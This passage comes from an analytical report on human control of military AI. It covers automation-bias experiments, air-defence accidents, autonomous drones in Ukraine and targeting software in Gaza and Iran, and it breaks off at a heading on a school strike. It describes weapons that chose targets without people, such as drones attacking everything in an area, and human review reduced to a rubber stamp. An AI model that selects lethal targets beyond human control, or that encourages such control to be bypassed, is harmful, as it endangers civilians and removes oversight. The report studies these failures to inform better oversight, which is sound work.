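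Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. One person checking all of one tool's solutions would have had about 0.6 seconds for each. A commander needs only a few good options for each problem, so software would have to choose which ones to show, and the person would never see the rest. The tools' errors may also have had common causes. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%. Testers who find such a fault before a battle can prevent far more errors than a reviewer who catches them one at a time.

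*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports the results of the third trial, held in September 2025. People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were workable. AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were workable. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen problems outside the staff's normal training and put the staff under stress. Real performance data are classified, so everyone used unclassified stand-ins. The staff had to learn these from about 20 pages of documents, while the company with the best tool had carefully converted the documents into a form its software could use. None of the tools was ready for operations, and producing options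 is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

These comparisons set people working without AI against either AI alone or people using AI, so they don't measure how much capability human control gives up. To measure the effect of a human check, the Air Force would have to compare the AI working alone with the same AI and a reviewer. The third trial does suggest a rough scale. If an officer spent five minutes checking a plan that software had made in one, the whole process would take six minutes, which is about a third of the time people took unaided but six times as long as the software alone.

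Staff who produce workable plans only 48% of the time may not recognise an unworkable one, which is a harder problem for defenders of human review. Spotting a flaw is often easier than making a plan without one, but the trial did not test whether staff could do it. Other reports describe faster decisions, which are a benefit only if errors do not increase too. In July 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reported them in another battle-management experiment, and in September Henley (2026) wrote that the latest DASH trial had significantly accelerated the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

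### Whether people catch wrong advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had 135 university students play drone operators. To make the students take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the destruction a drone strike causes. In each of twelve rounds, a student saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the student said which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its opinion, the student answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had warned that it could be wrong, and its opinions were random.

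When the robot disagreed, students changed their answers 58% of the time. They had been right in 72% of rounds, but their accuracy fell to 54% after the robot disagreed. In a second experiment, conducted online with 423 American adults, participants changed their answers 67% of the time and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing. In both experiments, people reversed more than 60% of their decisions about whether to fire. The robot disagreed in half the rounds, so the loss of accuracy over a whole session was roughly half as large.

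Given what they believed, participants had reason to defer to the robot. They could not look at the marked photographs again, nobody told them how often the robot was right, and the online group rated it better at the task than themselves. The experiments therefore show what happens when people cannot check a machine and overestimate it. Participants were less willing to abandon a judgment that the people in the photograph were civilians than a judgment that they were enemies. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that people may resist wrong advice to kill more than wrong advice to hold fire.

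People defer less to advice when they can check it themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft to identify as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After each answer, most participants received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their minds. Half of the advice was wrong. Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice.

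People with some background in AI were the most likely to follow its advice. Their predicted chance of changing their answer on an AI's advice was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round right changed their answer on an AI's advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. In the harder rounds, with less time or more of the aircraft hidden, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer on an AI's advice. These rounds combined time pressure with poorer pictures, so the results don't show how much of the increase came from time pressure.

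A later study casts doubt on Horowitz and Kahn's expectation that ordinary adults would do this task much as low-ranking military staff would. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point in May 2025, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For the rounds with wrong advice alone, the predicted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as sex and skill in the practice rounds.

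Those figures count only people who switched their answer, so they miss cases in which someone had already misidentified the aircraft and the AI wrongly confirmed it. In a real attack those errors would go through, so the figures don't show that cadets catch more than 90% of an AI's errors. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than automation bias. But they count anyone who did not switch as having rejected the advice. The cadets' figures cover 516 rounds, close to the number of easy rounds in which they would have received any AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which correct advice confirmed an answer that was already correct. The true rate of distrust is probably much lower.

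The difference between cadets and the public is more solid, though its cause is unclear. West Point teaches cadets about AI and decisions in war, and the cadets knew they might one day use such systems. The public sample came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before chatbots were common. Whatever the cause, the tendency to follow wrong advice varies with the people and with how easily they can check the advice, so armies need not accept it as fixed.

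People may be more suspicious of a machine's moral advice than of its advice about what is in a picture. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, many people who received a robot's advice doubted its moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None reported following the advice blindly, but these are self-reports, and people may not notice how much advice influences them.

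A reliable machine may be harder to supervise than an erratic one. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore reduce the share of its remaining errors that a reviewer catches. The calculations in earlier sections held that share constant.

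### Designs that might help

One common proposal is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook's participants did this, and most still deferred to the robot when it disagreed. They might have deferred more if the robot had answered first, but none of these experiments included a group that tested this. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which similar measures reduced overtrust in planning healthy meals, though that result may not carry over to decisions about a strike. Judging first also suits some uses better than others, because an officer can easily assess a known building before seeing the software's rating of it, but can't do the same for a vehicle that only the software has found.

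In the 2024 analysis, showing people the machine's confidence levels or explanations made no significant difference. The 2026 analysis links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. This is weak evidence that explanations improve supervision, because people would also gain if explanations simply persuaded them to follow a good machine more often, and explanations could also persuade them to follow a bad one.

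Information about testing had a clearer effect on the cadets. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser, AI or human, had supposedly been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The public barely distinguished between the two levels of testing. An army could use this effect by giving operators an honest record of where a program fails, such as at dusk or in snow. But the effect is dangerous if the army exaggerates that record, since the supposedly well-tested adviser in the experiment was wrong just as often as the other.

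The most promising design gives people and machines different parts of the task. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis did this, and the gain they showed was too uncertain to support a conclusion. In the newer analysis, combinations that divided the work did better than those that didn't, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the machine. Vaccaro and colleagues call this result exploratory because the experiments may differ in other ways. For targeting, software might track vehicles while an officer judges whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians. The officer would no longer recheck work that the software does better, but nobody would check the tracking, so it would have to be reliable by itself.

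*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023), from the Dutch research institute TNO, describes several such divisions. In one, a drone surveys an area by itself until the person watching sees civilians and takes over. In another, the person decides before the flight that the drone may not fly low over civilians. A third gives the machine just enough moral reasoning to recognise a sensitive situation and hand it to a person. The person must pay constant attention in the first division and anticipate problems before the flight in the second. The third fails without warning if the machine does not recognise the situation. The researchers say that such patterns support human control but do not guarantee it.

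### What a simulated attack leaves out

Holbrook's first group was mostly young women taking part for course credit, and the second came from a website that pays people to answer surveys. West Point cadets are closer to the people who will supervise weapons, but they have not yet commanded anyone in combat. Real operators spend months with a system and see some of its mistakes. They could learn from that experience when to doubt the system, or they could become complacent if the mistakes are rare.

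Half of the advice in these experiments was wrong or contradicted the participant, and no army would knowingly field a targeting program that bad. The errors also had nothing to do with what people found difficult, but in war the software's errors will often fall on cases that people find difficult too. If an enemy builds a convincing decoy of a rocket launcher, it may fool both the software and the officer watching the same video, and then even a careful officer won't catch the mistake.

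The tasks are also much simpler than deciding on an attack. Participants judged whether a wing was tapered, which has a correct answer, but there may be no correct answer to whether the death of a family would be excessive. They did not have to watch a street for several minutes and notice that it had filled with people. They also decided alone, whereas an officer may have analysts and a lawyer to consult and a commander demanding results. Kahn and colleagues point out that staff could trust a system more than it deserves because they are following their army's own procedures, and no test of individual bias would detect that.

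Researchers also cannot reproduce the fear of combat. Holbrook and colleagues thought that their participants took the task seriously but admitted that it was not particularly stressful. Stress might make operators rely more on a machine, or make them stick to a first impression. Simulations are therefore a poor guide to how often operators will defer to a machine in combat. But hundreds of participants approved random advice about whom to kill after being reminded that children might die, which is enough to refute the claim that a person's approval always protects against a machine's errors.

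### How to test for meaningful control

Van Diggelen and colleagues propose three measures of whether a team of people and machines is under meaningful human control. The first is experienced control, which researchers can assess by asking people whether they felt in charge. The second is moral ability, meaning whether the person had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation to decide well and understand the moral consequences. The third is whether the team's actions matched the person's own values, which researchers can assess by asking afterwards whether the decisions were ethically appropriate.

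They tried out part of this with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion in a block of flats. The scenario teamed soldiers with unarmed, dog-shaped robots to search for victims or gather intelligence. Several soldiers said that control was important but should not mean approving many of the robots' actions, because that would add to their workload. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing. In response, the team added a limit on communication to its requirements and suggested that people make more of the decisions beforehand. A test with eight people can reveal a problem in a design, but it is far too small to show how often that problem would lead to a wrong decision.

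Feelings of control are unreliable evidence by themselves. Holbrook's participants became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale when the robot agreed with them, even though its agreement carried no information. Asking officers afterwards whether a decision fit their values has a different weakness, because they may approve of a careless decision that happened to hurt nobody. Moral ability comes closest to what sufficient human control requires. An army can test much of it directly by planting errors in exercises and varying how long officers have to find them.

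Testing how often officers catch a program's errors becomes harder as the program improves. If it is wrong once in a hundred proposals, an officer must review 1,000 proposals to see about ten errors. Catching eight of those ten is consistent with a true catch rate of about 45% to 97%. Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate from fewer proposals, but officers who see an error every few minutes are likely to check more carefully than they would in a war with a program that is nearly always right.

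## Autonomous weapons in use

Exercises cannot reproduce the experience of working for months in a real war with a machine that is nearly always right. But navies and armies have used automatic air defences for more than forty years, and official investigators have examined several cases where these weapons killed the wrong people or failed to fire. The evidence on autonomous drones in Ukraine is newer and more limited, and most of it comes from people with a stake in what it shows.

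### Seconds to stop a missile

The Phalanx gun has an automatic mode because its crew would have almost no time to fire it manually. A missile flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second comes over the horizon perhaps 25 kilometres away, about 80 seconds before it hits. But the Phalanx, a ship's last defence, can hit the missile only within roughly 1.5 kilometres, which leaves about five seconds. Even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and react, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019). The missile travels 150 metres in that time, and a sailor who must judge whether the radar contact is real needs much longer.

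If the crew had to approve each burst of fire from a ship's Phalanx gun, the ship would lose most of the gun's protection. Requiring approval would also spare few lives, because an incoming missile has nobody aboard. The crew instead decides when to switch on the automatic mode, and that decision can go wrong too. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate Stark, and 37 sailors died. The ship's Phalanx had not malfunctioned, but the crew had left it on standby and did not switch it to automatic in time. The gun might not have saved the sailors even in automatic mode, since the ship's superstructure obstructed its view in that direction, but on standby it could not stop the missiles.

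Automatic fire has also caused accidents. In 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate Jarrett fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse an Iraqi missile. The system failed to distinguish the decoy from a threat, and several rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died. In 1996, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. Crews can reduce this danger by keeping friendly ships and aircraft out of the gun's short range, which is much easier at sea than over a town.

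### Aegis and the Vincennes

Aegis connects a ship's radar to missiles with a much longer range, so its crew often has minutes instead of seconds to respond. The commander sets rules in advance, called doctrine in the US Navy, that define a threat by features such as its speed, height, course, distance and reply to an electronic identification signal. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes the system's modes. In manual mode, people direct each attack. In the intermediate modes, the system prepares the shot but waits for a person's approval. In the most automatic mode, it fires at anything that matches the rules unless a sailor stops it. A commander can reserve that mode for emergencies, such as a salvo of low, fast missiles heading straight for the ship.

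On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but people made the decision to fire. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles with the captain's authorisation. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had recorded an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members had told the captain it was a fighter descending towards the ship. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and unconscious distortion of the data may have misled the crew.

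This was mainly a human failure, but the equipment made it easier. The large screens in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to read its height from a smaller display several times and compare the numbers. The commander of the nearby frigate Sides, which had older equipment, judged that the aircraft was no threat. An automatic mode limited to low, fast contacts would not have fired at an airliner above 12,000 feet. But a mode that covered any aircraft the crew had labelled hostile might have, because even without a human making the final decision, it would have relied on the crew's mistaken label.

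People can also make this kind of mistake without an automatic weapon, even when they are fully in the loop. Technology and Society describes how, in 1994, American fighter pilots patrolling northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. A controller on an American radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter the area, but the colleague aboard who was talking to the fighter pilots did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors that contributed to the accident.

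### Patriot's mistakes in 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Like ship defences, it has an automatic mode because ballistic missiles arrive very fast and several may arrive together. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The British Ministry of Defence's accident report (2004) found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad. The battery's identification equipment lacked some of the necessary codes, and the aircraft's own equipment had probably failed. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of air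 traffic. The crew had the authority to reject the computer's classification but almost no independent information to check it against, and its training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Scharre, the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. A commander ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The crew had left the system in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The system had produced the false track, but the handover also failed, because the commander did not realise that the order would remove the last human decision.

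A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot was largely automatic, which suited the heavy missile attacks it was designed for. But in Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If a system mistook one in 10,000 of those missions for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine genuine ones, so almost a third of its alarms would be false. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which might have saved the airmen but would be dangerous in a heavy missile attack.

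One compromise is to let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles, which no friendly aircraft resembles, and require human approval for everything else. This rule would have saved the Tornado only if the Patriot battery's crew had also had better information. It would not have saved White, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile.

The death tolls in these cases do not show which arrangement is safer. The Vincennes, under direct human control, killed far more people than Patriot did in 2003, but it hit a crowded airliner, while Patriot hit small military aircraft. Accident reports also leave out the attacks that automatic fire stopped and the airliners that careful crews left alone. They are better evidence of how control fails. In several of these cases, someone could have stopped the attack but lacked the right information.

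### Jamming and the last kilometre

In Ukraine, most of the pressure to reduce human control comes from jamming. The pilot of a small attack drone watches video from its camera and steers by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and it is most effective near the target. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the signal from a jammer 100 metres from the drone is 10,000 times as strong when it reaches the drone as the signal from an equally powerful transmitter ten kilometres away. Hills and buildings can also block the radio link when the drone dives. The pilot therefore often loses the link just before the attack.

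Onboard guidance lets a drone complete its attack without a link to the pilot. The pilot flies it towards a target and marks the target on the screen, and software then tracks the target's image and steers the drone into it. According to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, the software guides the drone for the final 100 to 1,000 metres. The pilot still chooses the target, so such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, but the pilot may be unable to call off the attack. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre, and someone could walk into its path in that time.

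The best available estimates of drone hit rates come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Bondar, a former adviser to Ukraine's government, puts the success rate at around 10 to 20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 percent with it. An army would therefore need, on average, five to ten drones per successful attack without autonomous navigation and fewer than one and a half with it.

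These rates are rough. The drones with and without guidance may have attacked different targets in different conditions, and CSIS attributes some of the earlier failures to unskilled pilots, so jamming does not explain the whole difference. Precision was "not very high", and Ukrainian forces expected a hit within a reasonable radius rather than at an exact point. That may be enough against a truck in a field but not against one parked beside a house. The figures date from March 2025, and both sides have changed their drones and jammers since.

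Even so, a gain this large is probably real, and armies can have it while a person still picks every target. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, reported in June that pilots still flew drones to the target by hand and left only the last stretch to software. The figures therefore do not support the claim that, to overcome jamming, armies must let machines choose whom to attack.

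For targets within reach, a cable can prevent jamming without any loss of human control. Some drones unroll a thin optical fibre behind them that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about 20%. The pilot can watch and steer until impact. But the drone has to carry the spool, can fly only as far as the fibre reaches, and may lose its connection if the fibre snags.

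### Ten drones near Bakhmut

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist published *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (listed by the Oxford Internet Institute, 2026). The claim came from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, at a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy. He said that Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters to the front two years earlier in a "Terminator mode", in which they searched an area and attacked what they found. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024.

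The ten AI-controlled drones used in Ukraine had no link to a person and sent back no video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that piloted drones flew over afterwards and found the result, which Kokhanovskyy gave as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". People chose the area and the time but not the targets. Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that everything in the area would be dead. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that he said his company had not repeated the test.

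If the drones really attacked everything they detected, they were limited by area but not by type of target. They would have attacked wounded soldiers, medics and soldiers trying to surrender, all of whom the law forbids attacking. Several hundred residents were still living in Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, and any inside the search area could have been attacked too. Operators could use the piloted drones to count bodies and wreckage afterwards, but not to see what the soldiers had been doing when they were attacked.

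The test also provides little evidence about capability. Ten drones killed two soldiers and destroyed a truck, but nobody has published how many targets were in the area, how many drones missed, or whether the soldiers were in the truck. Without those details, the test can't be compared with the 70 to 80 percent that CSIS gives for drones whose pilots choose the target. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown that keeping people in the loop is more effective. That would explain why the company did not repeat it, but so would political caution. Ukraine bans fully autonomous final targeting of people, although officials at the press event said the government was discussing looser rules with companies. Kokhanovskyy is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones. It still needs a person at the last step, Small Wars Journal (2026) reported in June.

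The word "first" in the headline is doubtful too. A United Nations panel's 2021 report on Libya left it unclear whether Turkish-made drones had already attacked people autonomously there in 2020. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) cites reports from 2023 and 2024 that some Ukrainian munitions struck without human approval at the end of their flight. Bondar said in an interview about the CSIS report, Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that "killer robots" were not yet deployed in Ukraine. If Kokhanovskyy's account is true, the test had taken place months before the interview, and Bondar, a well-informed specialist, either did not know of it or did not count a single trial as deployment.

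### Three deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian fixed-wing Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had probably been choosing its own final target. Ukrainian officials and specialists told the newspaper that people had sent the drone to the station and that its software was supposed to find propane tanks there, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded before reaching the tanks.

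Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes the physical evidence from this drone and others that struck the city. Each finding supports a different part of the Ukrainian account.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antennas for an operator, and no radio signals from a group of about six drones | Nobody was steering or watching | The drones could have been flying to fixed points |
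| Images of the terrain stored in an Nvidia minicomputer | The drone could find its way without a pilot | Whether it could also choose a target |
| Code naming the kinds of objects to recognise and attack | The software could choose a target | Whether it had done so before the fatal crash |

The findings make it very likely that nobody could control the drone at the end of its flight, and probable that Russia had designed it to select its own target. On 1 July, before the attack, InternetUA's *Це поганий знак* (2026) ("This is a bad sign") quoted Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, on a Molniya that had attacked with only a camera and a computer aboard. This report strengthens the conclusion because it shows that Ukraine did not invent the design afterwards to explain the deaths.

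The evidence about the fatal drone is weaker. New York Times reporters photographed the Nvidia modules inside two other drones, but their article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. The experts who examined the code were Ukrainian. Nvidia confirmed that the photographs showed its Jetson Orin, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars and is widely available through resellers, but this does not establish what the computer was doing in the drones.

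Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely correct, the drone flew into a building, as piloted drones sometimes do, and its software did not mistake the three people for propane tanks. A pilot with working video might have steered round the building, or seen people and turned away. But somebody had already decided to send a bomb to a petrol station in a city, where almost any failure could kill civilians. Unless the station served a military purpose for Ukraine, it was not a lawful target, however well the drone flew.

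In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths, given that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Perhaps nobody did, but people can still be responsible for deaths they did not intend. If an artillery crew fires recklessly into a town and a shell falls short and kills a family, people can blame the crew. In Zaporizhzhia, whoever launched the drone could easily have foreseen that it might hit something else on the way and crash near the target. His question is harder to answer when a weapon does something its users could not have foreseen.

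### Whether limits on area and target protected anyone

The drone in Zaporizhzhia was limited by its users to one petrol station and one kind of object, while the drones near Bakhmut apparently attacked anything in a patch of the front line. Yet the known civilian deaths occurred in Zaporizhzhia, despite the tighter limits. The risk to civilians depends less on the size of the area than on whether civilians are in it. A Phalanx fires at anything that moves like a missile, but it seldom endangers civilians because few are within range of a warship at sea.

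Limits also define only what a weapon is supposed to attack. They don't prevent it from crashing on the way, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia flew over a city to reach the tanks. Its users could have made that less dangerous by choosing a route over empty ground or using a warhead that armed only after the software had recognised its target. The moral case for setting limits before launch therefore depends on those limits covering the whole flight, including what happens when the weapon fails.

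The attackers in Zaporizhzhia would have lost little by exercising careful human control. A petrol station doesn't move, so they could have taken days to study it. The crew of a ship under missile attack doesn't have that time. Technology and Society argues that for fixed targets, people exercise the most meaningful control when they approve the target, often long before the attack. But people can still make bad decisions when they have time. In 1999, an American aircraft dropped a precision-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the officials who reviewed the target did not notice the error.

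Autonomy probably let Russia use drones on a larger scale. Meduza reports that Russia launched the drones in waves, and a drone without a radio link needs no pilot during the flight and has no link for jammers to block. An army short of trained pilots might value that highly. But there are no figures from the cases near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia for how many more military targets such an army would hit, so these cases cannot show that the gain is large enough to justify the added danger to civilians.

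### Claims by makers and armies

The only source for the Bakhmut test is Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones and whose claim that "everything will be dead" might appeal to customers. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Ukraine also has reasons to publicise Russian weapons that kill civilians without human control, including its wish for tighter restrictions on the supply of Western chips. Both accounts may still be true, but the one about the Russian drones is better supported because the drones left physical evidence that other people can examine.

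Official statements about human control can also be true of most units but not all. Ukrainian officers told Radio Slobodna Evropa (*Ukrajina testira dronove s umjetnom inteligencijom*, 2026) that people still decide whether to use lethal force. But Meduza quotes the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov as saying that Ukraine's forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests, which could mean that the systems have killed no one or that no one has been able to check.

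Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may leave no video or operator's log. The minicomputers in Zaporizhzhia were an exception because some of the drones failed to explode and, according to Ukrainian officials, the data was not encrypted. Investigators would need records of every flight, including the ones that hit nothing, to establish how well such weapons distinguish soldiers from civilians. An army could make the drones store their video and could send another drone to film the attack, but it would then have to show the recordings to someone outside the army.

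## Targeting software in use

A drone without a data link may leave no record of why it attacked. Targeting software leaves more evidence, because analysts, planners and commanders all work with it before anyone fires, and a person formally approves each strike. But armed forces publish little about how they use it, and most public information about its use in Gaza and Iran comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

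### From sensor data to a target list

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017 to search drone video for militants' hideouts. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven now combines radar signals, satellite images, intercepted communications and other data in a single picture. Commanders previously had to consult eight or nine separate systems. Anthropic's language model Claude, which was added to Maven in late 2024, scans and summarises documents. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* reports that Claude was still part of Maven when the war with Iran began, even though Anthropic and the Pentagon were already disputing its contract.

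The route from data to attack has roughly six steps, and a person can intervene at each.

| Step | What the software does | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Combines images, signals and older intelligence records | Check how old a record is and whether other sources agree |
| Identify | Marks possible vehicles, buildings or people | Look at the image and correct the label |
| Nominate and rank | Lists targets that fit chosen criteria, in order of importance | Change the criteria or remove a target |
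| Match | Proposes a unit, a weapon and a direction of attack | Choose a smaller weapon, another time or no attack |
| Approve | Sends the plan to a commander | Approve, refuse or ask for more information |
| Assess | Uses damage reports to produce a new list | Find out who died before the next round |

A commander's approval at the fifth step can miss an error made at the first. Suppose a database entry from 2012 describes a building as a barracks. The software finds the entry during a search for military sites, ranks the building fortieth and proposes a missile. The commander sees a symbol on a map, a rank and a weapon. If the building has since become a clinic, the commander won't find out unless someone reopens the entry or looks at a recent photograph.

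How much the software contributes depends on the target. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Fixed targets usually come from a list that Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, has compiled over decades. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers check the targets again in the day or two before a strike. If the reviewers notice something odd, they would normally ask for an automated comparison of old and new satellite images.

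Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon figures cited by Air Force Times. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are too old to show how accurate Maven is now. They also measure how well it recognises things in pictures, which would not reveal whether a written record is out of date.

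### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) described an Israeli program of the same name that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The article, for the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said Lavender scored people by how closely their data resembled that of known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people, and their homes, for possible air strikes. The Conversation describes a companion program, Where's Daddy?, that alerted the military when a marked person came home, often to their family.

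The army gave officers general permission to use Lavender's lists and did not require them to check why the program had listed someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source in the article, quoted by Longreads (2024), said officers often served only as a "rubber stamp". This source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the person was male.

That check could catch the program's mistake if it had wrongly marked a woman, but not if it had wrongly marked a man. If nine out of ten people wrongly marked were men, the check would catch at most one mistake in ten.

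The officers also said that the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, a figure that came from checking a sample of several hundred names. If the sample contained 300 names, the true rate was probably between 7% and 13%. At 10%, the list of 37,000 would have included 3,700 people who were not militants even by the army's definition. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not a count of deaths. The error rate would have risen if officers lowered the score needed to mark someone.

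Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. Fifty officers could complete the ten-minute checks in a little over two weeks. Many of these targets were not urgent, because the army expected to find them at home later, although some might have fought in the meantime. But if establishing that someone is a militant takes two hours, the same officers would need about six months, and the army would have had to attack far fewer people or assign many more officers.

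At least one senior officer had seen human review mainly as an obstacle. In a 2021 book published under a pen name, the commander of Unit 8200, an elite Israeli intelligence unit, described a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets, according to the investigation as quoted by Progressive Hub. This supports the officers' account of the army's priorities, but a book written two years before the war cannot show what commanders ordered during it.

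The Israeli military denied the central claim in an April 2024 statement to the Guardian, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and assess the expected harm to civilians. This part of the denial does not contradict the sources, since such rules could exist even if officers spent only 20 seconds on a name. But the two accounts of what Lavender did conflict, and outsiders cannot inspect the program to find out which is right.

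The officers said the army was at times willing to kill 15 or 20 civilians to kill one junior militant. The military denied having a policy of killing people in their homes on a large scale. If the officers are right, many of the deaths followed from a limit on civilian deaths that people had set, and neither more accurate software nor a perfect check of each target's identity would have prevented them.

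### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. The total had passed 13,000 by 8 April, according to a White House count that Klare cites. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all the strikes.

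Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, said that AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Striking quickly can stop an enemy from moving its missiles, repairing its radars or firing back, so the speed may have saved American, Israeli and other lives, though nobody has published an estimate of how many. The average of 86 seconds does not show how long anyone spent on a particular target, because many people could work at once and planners had chosen many of the targets long before the war. Klare writes that officers "supposedly" reviewed every target, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear exactly how the military used the system.

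### The school in Minab

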